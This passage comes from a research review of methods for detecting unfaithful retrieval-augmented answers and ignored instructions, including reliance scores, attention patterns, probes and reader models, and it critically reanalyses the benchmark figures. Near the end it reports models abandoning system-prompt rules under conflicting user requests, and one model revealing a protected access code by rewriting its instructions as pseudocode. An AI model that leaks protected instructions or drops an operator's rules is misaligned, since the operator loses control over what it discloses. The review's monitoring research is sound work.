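| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

LUMINA's large lead over ReDeEP comes from HalluRAG, where the test set seems to have been very small. The reported precision and recall figures are consistent with 79 answers per model, of which only 10 to 20 were hallucinations. The two methods are close on RAGTruth, where the results are probably more reliable. For Mistral-7B, plain entropy did almost as well as either method, and another uncertainty method, Focus, did slightly better than both, scoring 0.78.

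Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the causes of 100 errors on RAGTruth. Of the missed hallucinations, 64% were in summaries that were mostly faithful, so averaging hid the unfaithful part. Bouke's sentence scores address this problem. Of the false alarms, 32% came from wrong labels and 24% from poor documents. When the documents don't contain the answer, the model has little in them to rely on, so LUMINA may flag even a correct response that the answer is missing.

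LUMINA also worked when one model scored another's answers. Llama-2-7B found hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's answers at least as well as Llama-3-8B did. As with Bouke's scores, these scores measure the scoring model's reliance, which weakens the explanation that LUMINA works by measuring the reliance of the model that wrote the answer.

### When memory supports a citation

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic objection to ReDeEP, which is that its context score counts the whole prompt as evidence, including the instructions and the user's question. A model could then get a high score by attending closely to the question while ignoring the documents. The score also includes attention to the first token, which often acts as an attention sink and contains no evidence.

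The objection may depend on the implementation. Yeh and colleagues describe ReDeEP's score as using tokens from the retrieved documents, and Tan and colleagues match answers to sentences from the documents. Anyone who reuses the method should check which text it counts.

FACTUM looks for citations that point to a document that doesn't support the claim. It takes four measurements when the model writes the number of the cited document:

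- How closely the citation matches the document text that the model attends to, excluding the rest of the prompt.
- How much attention goes to the first token.
- How much the feed-forward layers change the model's activations, measured by the length of the change.
- Whether the attention and feed-forward layers push the activations in the same direction.

Dassen and colleagues had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 news documents, and used a larger Llama model to label the citations. The 8-billion-parameter model produced 465 correct citations and 107 bad ones. A simple classifier separated correct citations from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.54 using ReDeEP's two scores, 0.68 using their replacements in FACTUM, and 0.74 using all four measurements together.

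The replacements changed both of ReDeEP's scores at once, so this does not show that counting the whole prompt was ReDeEP's problem. The classifier matters too, since a different one raised ReDeEP's result to 0.61. Perplexity, which needs no classifier and does not measure reliance, reached 0.67. Even FACTUM's best version had a precision of 33%, so about two out of three of its warnings were false alarms.

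More importantly, the feed-forward layers were more active for correct citations than for bad ones in both models, the opposite of what ReDeEP's approach would predict. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge corroborates the text it is given, as in Islam and colleagues' supportive case. The two findings may not conflict directly, because ReDeEP measures changes in word probabilities, while FACTUM measures the size of a change in activations, and only at the citation number. But they make it hard to defend a general rule that a large contribution from memory indicates an unfaithful output.

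### Attention patterns that differ between models

A general-purpose detector would ideally rely on a pattern that means the same thing in every model. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. Llama and Mistral spread their attention more widely across earlier tokens during hallucinations. Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B showed little such difference, but their tokens each attended more to themselves during hallucinations, a pattern that was mostly reversed in Llama and Mistral.

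A detector that flags widely spread attention might therefore work on Llama and fail on Phi-4. Jalilifard and colleagues concluded that simple properties of attention are not enough, and trained a separate classifier for each model on several measurements from every attention head. The classifiers' AUROCs ranged from about 0.74 to 0.85.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to unfaithful answers, because the questions came without documents. A hallucination in these tests was a false answer, often about something the model may never have learned. Still, the differences between models suggest that an attention threshold chosen on one model may not work on another.

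### HIDE and the length of the answer

*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents HIDE, a method that requires no training. HIDE selects up to 20 keywords from the prompt and the same number from the output, then takes their activations from a middle layer. It uses a version of the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a general test of statistical dependence, to measure how strongly the two sets of activations are related. A low score suggests that the output has become detached from the input.

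With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HIDE had an AUROC of 0.80 on SQuAD and 0.73 on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams. Chatterjee and colleagues compared it only with other methods that need no training, such as perplexity and agreement among several generated answers. They did not compare it with a model that checks the answer against the passage.

There is also reason to doubt that HIDE measures dependence on the input. HSIC starts from the similarity of each pair of keywords within the prompt, and of each pair within the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all these similarities are close to 1, HIDE's modified formula reduces to

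score = (n − 1) / n²

where n is the number of keywords. That is 0.25 for two keywords, 0.09 for ten and 0.05 for twenty, regardless of what the words mean.

Three reported details suggest that this happened. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.25. The method worked equally well at settings that push all the similarities towards 1. A standard formula that removes the effect of constant similarities gave scores no higher than 0.00000000003.

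The number of keywords can't exceed the number of tokens in the output. At the average threshold of 0.12, HIDE would then accept most answers of two to seven tokens and flag almost all longer ones. This could still produce a good AUROC on SQuAD, where the reference answers are short phrases and an output counted as correct only if it closely matched the reference. A long output would often fail to match, even if faithful to the passage.

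Chatterjee and colleagues report a related failure. One-token outputs always score zero, so HIDE flags the correct answer "Greece" to a question about where *Captain Corelli's Mandolin* is set. In an airline's chatbot, "90 days" might pass because it is short, while a careful explanation of the 45-day limit might be flagged.

### A probe for unsupported statements

Another approach is to train a probe to recognise unsupported statements without estimating reliance. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a separate model, the "observer", a source text and a sentence that followed it. A linear probe used the observer's activations at the final full stop to predict whether the source supported the sentence.

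They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really bad) with recall (the share of bad items that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probe had an F1 of 0.99 on sentences added to news summaries from CNN DailyMail and 0.97 on those from XSum, a set of BBC articles. Lookback Lens was 5 to 8 points behind. O'Neill and colleagues also wrote a harder test, ContraTales, in which the last sentence of a story may contradict the beginning. For example, a character described as bald might go for a haircut. On ContraTales, the probe's F1 fell to 0.75 and Lookback Lens's to 0.48. With a larger observer, the probe reached 0.84.

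Lookback Lens may do badly on these stories because a model can contradict the context while still attending to it. For example, a sentence about the bald man's haircut can draw heavily on the story and still be wrong. A low-reliance alarm cannot catch this misread case.

The near-perfect scores on news are probably too optimistic. A language model wrote both kinds of sentence, and it was told to invent a detail for the bad ones. The probe may have learned to recognise this kind of invented detail. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that natural errors may differ and that their results may overstate performance.

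### Does strengthening the link to the context reduce errors?

If low reliance causes errors, increasing reliance should prevent some of them. One way to study this is with text watermarking, which subtly changes a model's choice of words so that software can later identify the text as machine-written. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) compares answers with and without a watermark when the evidence is in the context and the unwatermarked model can answer correctly. It reports that the altered words can change the direction of the answer and weaken the model's attention to the evidence as it continues writing.

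The evidence and the model's knowledge stay the same in this comparison, so the watermark must be responsible for the additional errors. But weaker attention could be a result of the errors and not their cause. Once a model has written a wrong word, it may attend less to the passage that contradicts it. To determine which is the case, an experiment has to restore attention while keeping the watermark, and then count the remaining errors.

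O'Neill and colleagues tried a related intervention while Gemma-2-2B was writing news summaries. They pushed the model's activations along the direction their probe had learned, rather than changing its attention. A strong push towards "unsupported" produced hallucinations in 86% of summaries, as judged by GPT-4.1. An equally strong push the other way produced them in 35%, but 84% of the summaries from this second push contained repeated text, compared with less than 5% from the first.

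The direction clearly affects what the model writes. However, a model that repeats itself has fewer chances to invent anything, so the lower rate may not mean that it used the article better. Repetitive passages also got the probe's lowest scores on ordinary web text, so repetition may be part of what the probe detects.

### Errors missing from the benchmark

All these results depend on labels, and RAGTruth's labels are incomplete. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when annotators re-examined 408 RAGTruth answers for a new version, RAGTruth++, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues then rechecked the labels for the whole test set. Their version, RAGTruth-Enhance, has about 1.7 times as many unfaithful answers as the original.

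Unmarked errors lower a good detector's measured AUROC, because each one it finds counts as a false alarm. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.90, but 30% of the answers marked as faithful contain errors that it scores the same way as marked errors. It can do no better than chance at telling a marked error from an unmarked one, so its measured AUROC is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.78.

The RAGTruth figures for LUMINA, ReDeEP and Bouke's method may therefore be too low. Better labels might not raise all three by the same amount, since the annotators probably missed subtle errors more often than obvious ones. A detector that finds mostly obvious errors would benefit less.

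The new labels have their own bias, which probably favours detectors that use language models to read the text. For RAGTruth-Enhance, a language model compared its own judgments with the original labels, and people reviewed only the 1,546 answers where the two disagreed. An error that both the original annotators and the language model missed would usually stay unmarked. However, the researchers checked 70 of the other answers and found more than 98% of the labels correct.

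### Reading the answer against its source

A perfect reader could find every unfaithful answer just by comparing each answer with the context. Reliance scores can therefore improve detection only where actual readers make mistakes or are too expensive to use on every answer.

Tan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained a classifier on ReDeEP's two scores, taken from Qwen3-0.6B, and compared it with language models that simply read the financial documents and judged the answers. These are some of the F1 scores:

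| Detector | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using ReDeEP's scores | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 as a reader | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| RAGAS, a checking system using GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 as a reader | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as a reader | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Using a very small model's internal scores worked far better than asking it for a verdict, but the scores did not beat the best reader on either set of answers. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the classifier and GPT-5 had similar F1 scores but made very different kinds of errors. The percentages imply 83 unfaithful answers. The classifier caught 78 of them with 46 false alarms, while GPT-5 caught 55 with 5 false alarms. A company that can review many warnings might prefer the classifier, but one that blocks answers automatically would probably prefer GPT-5.

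The comparison also somewhat favours the classifier. Its training labels came from a text-checking model called LettuceDetect, supported by two language models, and the test labels apparently came from the same process. The classifier could learn the habits of these labellers, whereas GPT-5 had only an instruction. The classifier therefore learned partly to use internal scores to match the judgements of models that read the text.

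Checkers that compare an answer with the documents also vary widely in accuracy. In the LUMINA experiments, RefChecker, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against the documents, had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.64 on RAGTruth. RT4CHART also splits answers into claims, but checks each one against short sections of the context and then against the whole. Using GPT-4o mini on RAGTruth++, it had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for a single prompt to the same model and 0.42 for a commercial checker from Vectara. With GLM-4.7, a stronger model, it reached 0.89.

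Those F1 scores are less impressive if most of the answers contain errors. If 75% did, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.86. GLM-4.7 found 98% of the unfaithful answers with 81% precision, which might be only a small improvement on flagging everything. Unlike a reliance score, RT4CHART also returns the sentence that contradicts a claim, so a reviewer can check the warning quickly.

Some evidence supports using both kinds of detector together, but it comes from translation. Xu and colleagues ran their detectors on 10,000 news sentences, where hallucinations were rare. About 45% of the 20 translations that the source-contribution detector ranked most suspicious were hallucinations, compared with about 35% for LASER, which compares only the texts. Of the 9 translations that both detectors placed in their most suspicious 1%, 8 were hallucinations. The numbers are small, and part of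 the improvement may come from flagging fewer cases. But the two detectors made different mistakes, and a reliance score would need to make different mistakes from a good reader to be worth adding to one.

The case for adding a reliance score is weaker for RAG. None of these studies tested whether a strong reader becomes more accurate when it also has the score. Until someone does, it seems best to treat low reliance as a reason to have a reader check the answer, not as evidence that the answer is wrong.

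## When should a model trust its prior over its input?

A low reliance score indicates a problem only if the model should have relied on its context. Often it should, because the context may be the only source for an airline's refund rules or this morning's news. But documents also contain misprints, outdated figures and false claims, and repeating them can do harm. The score doesn't show how much reliance is right, so a monitor needs a separate standard for that.

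### Four cases

Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug, and the correct answer is 30 mg. The input document has a misprint, 300 mg, but the model answers 30 mg. If the misprint lowered the probability of that answer from 0.80 to 0.50, the difference in log probability is about −0.5 nats.

Now suppose the document correctly gives 30 mg, but the model learned an outdated limit of 20 mg and answers 20 mg. With the same two probabilities, the score is again −0.5, so it can't be used to distinguish this wrong answer from the right answer in the first case.

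The table also covers a misread document, using the 90-day refund figure from earlier, and a similar but wrong document, such as last year's accounts. All the scores are invented.

| Case | What the model does | Score | Alarm for low reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False document | Resists it | −0.5 nats | False alarm |
| False document | Follows it | 6.4 nats | Misses the error |
| Correct document | Overrides it from memory | −0.5 nats | Catches the error |
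| Relevant document | Misreads it | 6.0 nats | Misses the error |
| Similar but wrong document | Follows it | 8.7 nats | Misses the error |

The alarm catches only one of the four errors. It also flags the model that did not repeat the misprint, whose answer is true but unfaithful to the document. Negative scores still suggest that the document and the prior conflict, so a monitor could send these answers to someone who can check which source is right.

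One question in *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scanned financial records, asks for the combined balance of the states' unemployment accounts in June 1945. The answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 in "298" is faint and looks like a 6. Of 30 attempts, 16 misread it as a 6 and 11 were correct. As with the misread refund figure, the wrong answer's input reliance should be very high, and memory would not help. An agent could find the right digit by using more of the page, since other figures in the same table add up to the correct total.

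### How often models follow false documents

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou measured how six models handled documents with altered facts. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and asked each one with and without a document. They then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts, multiplying most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

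When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models kept their own answer in 4% to 7% of cases. Given equal opportunities for both errors, these models were far more likely to follow a wrong document, which a low-reliance alarm misses, than to reject a correct one, which it catches. Outside the experiment, the opportunities are not equal because most documents are presumably correct.

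Models followed the document less often when its error was larger, as in Abbas and colleagues' test with altered dates, and when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its answer without seeing the document. A 10-percentage-point rise in that probability went with a 4.5-point fall in the rate of following the document for the type of question where confidence mattered most, and a fall of about 1 point for the type where it mattered least.

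*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests newer models on 3,629 questions about news events, each with a short false passage written by Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Known" questions are those that the model answered correctly without a passage.

| Model | Events before training cutoff, known | Events before cutoff, all | Events after cutoff |
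|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.1% | 82.1% | 94.1% |

The first column is the closest comparison to the ClashEval figures, and GPT-5.1 did better on it than GPT-4o did in 2024, though the prompts and documents differ. The results in the last column are not as bad as they look, because the models could answer at most 10% of those questions without a passage and so usually had no knowledge of their own to weigh against it.

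Other tests found much higher rates for recent models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* put a single false sentence before each question, with no instructions, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Some of the facts were obscure, and a model may reasonably take a bare statement before a question as something the user wants it to assume. When the models had first committed to their own answers, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

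Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They took exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five models could answer, and generated documents arguing for a wrong option. Given these documents, the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly chose the wrong option, and only about a third of their answers mentioned the conflict. In a second experiment, where users asked for help with tasks such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. So models are least likely to flag the false documents that users are also least likely to notice.

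### Rewording the question

How much a model relies on its memory also depends on details that have little to do with the evidence. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated a 2023 experiment on 31 open-weight models. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They tried five wordings of the question with the same false statement.

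Qwen3-14B favoured the remembered capital in 0% of cases when the prompt was "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and in 95% when it was the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of rewording as 80 percentage points, but this result in the full paper is a change of 95 points. Older and smaller models could be much less sensitive to wording, with the four GPT-2 models changing by only 7 to 16 points.

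Text between the false statement and the question also affected the share of answers that followed the false statement. A paragraph about plant cells raised that share from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one Ministral model. Stating the false capital twice instead of once made every Pythia model follow it in at least 85% of cases.

These results are a serious problem for a fixed threshold. Suppose a company tests Qwen3-14B with the first wording, finds that its answers nearly always follow the document, and sets an alarm for any that don't. If it later adopts a template like the second wording, the alarm might go off for most questions, although neither the model nor the documents have changed. Those alarms would all be false in this experiment, because the remembered capitals are correct, but they would all be justified if the documents were correct and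 the model's memory was out of date.

The effect may be smaller in ordinary chatbots. Fouilhé and colleagues gave the models raw text without chat formatting, and few users write unfinished sentences that begin with "Of course". They also recorded which answer the model preferred but did not compute reliance scores. Rewording a question can change the answer's probability both with and without the document, so the reliance score might change more or less than the answers do.

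### The right statement among similar ones

A model can also have the correct document and still answer from a similar one. The company Seekr tested this in 2026 with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports. These are the shares of correct answers:

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
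|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| The results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row covers only the questions the models answered, and most of the drop there happened because the search found the wrong statement. In the second row, the correct statement was always present. Seekr used attribution scores to see which statement had shaped each answer, and concluded that the models sometimes relied on the wrong one.

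The finding is plausible but rests on few answers. With 80 questions, the drops of 10 and 5 points are 8 and 4 more errors. Seekr also has a commercial interest in the result, since its *AI & LLM Reference* describes the company's business as "trusted, explainable AI". Both models are fairly old.

Two papers provide some independent evidence of the general problem. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that when models searched the web, 32.7% of their errors came from sources on the right topic whose details didn't answer the question. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinRank* that company filings repeat similar facts across years and firms, so even a correct number can come from the wrong evidence.

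An alarm for low reliance on the whole context would miss these errors, but scoring each document separately could be more useful. If a question concerns 2021 and removing the 2020 statement has by far the largest effect on the answer, a monitor could flag the mismatch in years. This requires identifying which document the answer should come from, which is easy for a dated statement and harder for two drafts of a contract. Figures that appear in more than one statement would also make the scores less reliable, as repetition does for other removal scores.

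### Should a model follow its documents or weigh them?

One position is that a model should follow the supplied evidence strictly. The best argument for it is that the operator often knows things the model can't. An airline's refund deadline is whatever its policy says, so a model that gives a different deadline from memory is wrong. Facts also change. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before then needs to accept the correction. Strict following also makes answers easier to check, because a reviewer only has to compare them with the documents. Some benchmarks reward a model for following a document even when it contradicts well-known facts.

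The opposing position is that a model should weigh the evidence against what it knows. Wu and colleagues argue for this because search results contain errors and jokes, such as the web pages that apparently led Google's AI summaries to recommend putting glue on pizza. Documents can also contain deliberately hostile text. A user who asks about a drug dose presumably wants the correct dose, whatever the document says.

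Wu and colleagues weighed the two sources by having the model answer once with the document and once without it, then keeping the answer in which the model was more confident. Models tend to be very confident whenever they have a document, so a better version compares each answer's confidence percentile among answers given under the same condition. An answer with probability 0.95 might be only average among answers given with a document, while 0.80 might be unusually high among answers given without one, so the system would keep the second answer. Comparing percentiles raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

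However, ClashEval's accuracy figures give equal weight to cases where only the document was right and cases where only the model was right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset has an unusually high rate of false documents. On their figures, GPT-4o would side with the wrong source about 325 times in 1,000 conflicts split evenly between the two cases, and the correction would reduce this to about 192. If the document were right in 950 of the 1,000 conflicts, the correction would instead increase the errors from about 69 to 172, because it would reject many more correct documents. At these error rates, the correction helps only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts.

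Newer models may be able to resist false passages with less loss of accuracy on true ones. Lai and Huang tested a prompt that warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflicted. For events before the training cutoff, the prompt reduced how often GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to questions whose answers it knew, from 33.1% to 12.9%. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point in all five models. But the models' knowledge of these events was mostly still current. On events after the cutoff, the prompt reduced o4-mini's accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

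The better policy therefore depends mainly on which source is more likely to be right for a given type of question. Strictly following the input seems clearly better for questions about a company's own rules or recent events. When the question is about stable facts and the documents are unreliable, weighing the input against the prior seems better, especially if the model also tells the user about the conflict.

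### Setting an expected level of reliance

The company that deploys a model can settle this question by stating which source takes priority. Lai and Huang call this a design decision and show that companies can make it by accident. One of their prompts asked the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to use it as the primary basis for the answer. For events before the cutoff, o4-mini gave the false answer in 87.0% of cases with this prompt and in 33.9% with the original prompt. For later events, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check also increased false answers in all five models tested. The priority rule is therefore the more likely cause, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

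The imaginary airline might adopt a policy with three rules, each with its own expected level of reliance:

- Answers about refunds must come from the policy page. The expected level is high, so a low score triggers a review.
- The assistant may answer general travel questions, such as whether a passenger needs a passport, from its own knowledge. A score near zero is acceptable, but a clearly negative one triggers a review because it suggests a conflict.
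- The assistant must not take facts from customer reviews. The expected level is near zero, so a high score for a review triggers the alarm.

To set a threshold for the first rule, the airline could write test pages with invented refund deadlines, confirm that the assistant gives those deadlines, and record the scores. It could then use the 5th percentile of these scores as the threshold, as Le and colleagues did. The tests should use the same model, instructions and question format as the live system, and the airline should repeat them whenever any of these changes. None of these papers tested an alarm set this way, so its accuracy is unknown.

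Models don't always follow the policy. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, five models followed a false sentence nearly every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to 6% in one model but only to 71% in another. When a model has been told to use its own knowledge, high reliance on the input is the warning sign of an unfaithful output.

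Models may also be least likely to follow a document on facts that change, where an operator would most want a current document to take priority. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contexts were least persuasive, by a measure based on Du and colleagues' persuasion score, for facts that change over time or that people dispute. An airline that sets one threshold for all its questions could therefore see many alarms about fares and schedules, some of which would flag real errors.

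## Can the scores show that an instruction was ignored?

Reliance scores are harder to interpret for instructions than for documents, because an instruction can influence an answer that still violates it. A model can also comply with an instruction that had no effect, because it would have given the same answer anyway. When an instruction forbids something, complying means leaving it out, so the text may contain nothing to score.

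### An answer in under 50 words

Suppose the airline tells its assistant to answer in under 50 words, and an engineer tries four questions with and without that instruction. Each score is the log difference for the answer the assistant gave with the instruction present. The figures are invented.

| Case | Length without the instruction | Length with it | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 180 words | 180 words | 0 nats | Broken |
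| Shortened, but not enough | 180 words | 70 words | 12 nats | Broken |
| Short anyway | 12 words | 12 words | 0 nats | Obeyed |
| Stopped early | 180 words | 40 words | 3.6 nats | Obeyed |

A low-reliance alarm catches the ignored instruction but misses the 70-word answer, which the instruction clearly influenced. It also goes off wrongly for the 12-word answer. Such false alarms could be very common, since a rule such as "never give medical advice" makes no difference to the answers to most questions about luggage.

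In the last row, the 40 words are also the first 40 words of the 180-word answer, and they are about equally likely with or without the instruction. The instruction affects only the end marker, the token that finishes the answer. If the end marker's probability is 0.70 with the instruction and 0.02 without it, the difference in log probability is 3.6 nats. A program that leaves out the end marker would find almost no difference, and averaging over about 55 tokens would reduce the score to 0.06 nats per token.

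Real comparisons are also noisier than the 12-word case suggests. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) retested 21 models on tasks the models had already solved. They added five constraints to each prompt, drawn from features of the model's successful answer, such as its length or a keyword. Although the models had already met every constraint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of its tasks the second time, and the other models solved between 64% and 89%.

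The constraints did not cause all of this loss. When Qi and colleagues lengthened maths problems by the same amount without adding constraints, six models kept 93% to 98% of their successes, compared with 87% to 91% with constraints. This rewording alone therefore accounts for 20% to 70% of the loss, depending on the model. A fairer test of an instruction's influence would replace the instruction with neutral text of similar length instead of deleting it.

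### Forbidding a word

When an instruction forbids particular words, a monitor can score those words instead of the answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, wrote 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use that word. The model broke the rule more often when the word had been more likely without it. Rana fitted this formula to 40,000 answers:

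P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

Here P₀ is the word's probability without the prohibition. The formula gives a violation rate of 6% when P₀ is 0.1 and 39% when it is 0.9. An operator could use this to find risky prohibitions before deployment, although individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Comparing the word's probability with and without the prohibition is less useful for detecting a breach. For words with P₀ of at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the probability by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed and by 0.19 when it didn't. Part of this gap follows by definition, because a model that says the word must have given it a high probability. A fall from 0.95 to 0.76 is also a change of only −0.2 nats, so a prohibition that had some effect can be hard to distinguish from one that had none.

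The prohibition made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, perhaps because it mentioned the word. An alarm triggered by this increase would have caught 170 of the 624 failures, with about 240 false alarms. Searching the answer for the forbidden word would have caught all 624, since that is how Rana identified them.

Rana advises monitoring probabilities rather than attention, because attention did no better than chance at distinguishing failures from successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. These figures are averages over all attention heads, so they don't rule out a useful signal in a few heads.

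### Attention to constraints

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found more of a relationship between attention and instruction following in a study of reasoning. They tested 15 models with and without a request to reason step by step before answering. One benchmark was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a simple program can check, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Reasoning lowered nearly every model's score. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 90.6% to 90.2%. The models' reasoning often covered the content carefully, but their answers then exceeded a word limit or broke a rule by adding a helpful explanation.

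To study the cause, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a constraint. They then measured the average attention per marked token:

constraint attention = (1/|C|) · Σⱼ aⱼ

C is the set of marked tokens, |C| is their number and aⱼ is the attention that token j receives, averaged over all heads in a layer. They averaged this over the final answer, leaving out the reasoning, and subtracted the result with reasoning from the result without it. Attention usually fell when the model reasoned. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell further when reasoning reduced compliance than when reasoning improved it.

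A long passage of reasoning unavoidably takes some attention away from everything else, including the instruction. But Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and compliance, which suggests that this dilution isn't the main cause of the failures. However, their comparison is of averages in a very small model, and it doesn't show how many individual breaches a threshold on attention would catch, or that low attention caused them.

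Qi and colleagues found that, in seven models, attention to constraints was higher when the model got a maths problem wrong than when it got it right. This doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, who counted broken constraints rather than wrong solutions. But an operator who raised attention to constraints to stop a model from breaking them might get more wrong answers.

### Predicting compliance with a probe

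A probe can look for signs of compliance without assuming that they lie in attention. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, trained linear probes on a model's activations from before the model wrote anything, to predict whether it would follow an instruction. The AUROC was 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks absent from the training data, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on new types of instruction, which is little better than guessing. A probe trained on word limits might therefore be useless for a rule about which language to use.

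Heo and colleagues also pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with success. This raised the success rate only slightly, for example from 0.58 to 0.64. The direction was closely related to how the prompt was worded. The probe may therefore detect whether the model performs well with a particular wording, rather than whether the instruction has influenced the model.

The model's uncertainty does not reliably show that an instruction was ignored either. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) reports that existing uncertainty measures perform poorly on subtle breaches, and that using the model's internal states helps somewhat but is still inadequate in complex cases.

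### System prompts in long conversations

Operators usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, a text at the start of the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long chatbots follow such instructions. They gave two copies of a chatbot each its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and had a program score the reply. In a test of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt as the conversations went on and began to follow its partner's.

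Newer models last longer but still drift. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models in conversations of 50 turns, with instructions taken from real chats. They excluded instructions such as "Answer in proper English", which models usually follow unasked, so their results mostly avoid the problem of the 12-word answer. These are the average falls in accuracy between the first turn and the last:

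| Instructions | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% |

The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fell by no more than 12% with one instruction. When a new instruction replaced an old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, so distance from the instruction seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. But accuracy often fell faster after the replacement than it had at the start, so length probably has some effect too. According to the overview in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), compliance also falls as the number of instructions grows and as inputs and answers get longer.

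Fading is faster when a later message conflicts with the system prompt. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later had the user request French. The model answered in English 61.7% of the time with one unrelated exchange in between, and never with eight.

Not all of these failures involve forgetting. Kariyappa and Suh read the models' written reasoning in a larger set of conflicts and sorted the failures by where they began. When the conflicting instructions were close together, Qwen3.6-35B mostly mentioned both and obeyed the wrong one. As the distance grew, it more often failed to mention the system instruction.

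In another case, a system prompt told a model not to reveal the access code "noragrets". The model noted the rule in its reasoning, then revealed the code while rewriting its instructions as pseudocode. The instruction had influenced the output, since the output was a version of it. Low reliance would be a plausible warning sign when a model overlooks an instruction, but not when it considers the instruction and breaks it anyway.

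### Does restoring attention restore obedience?

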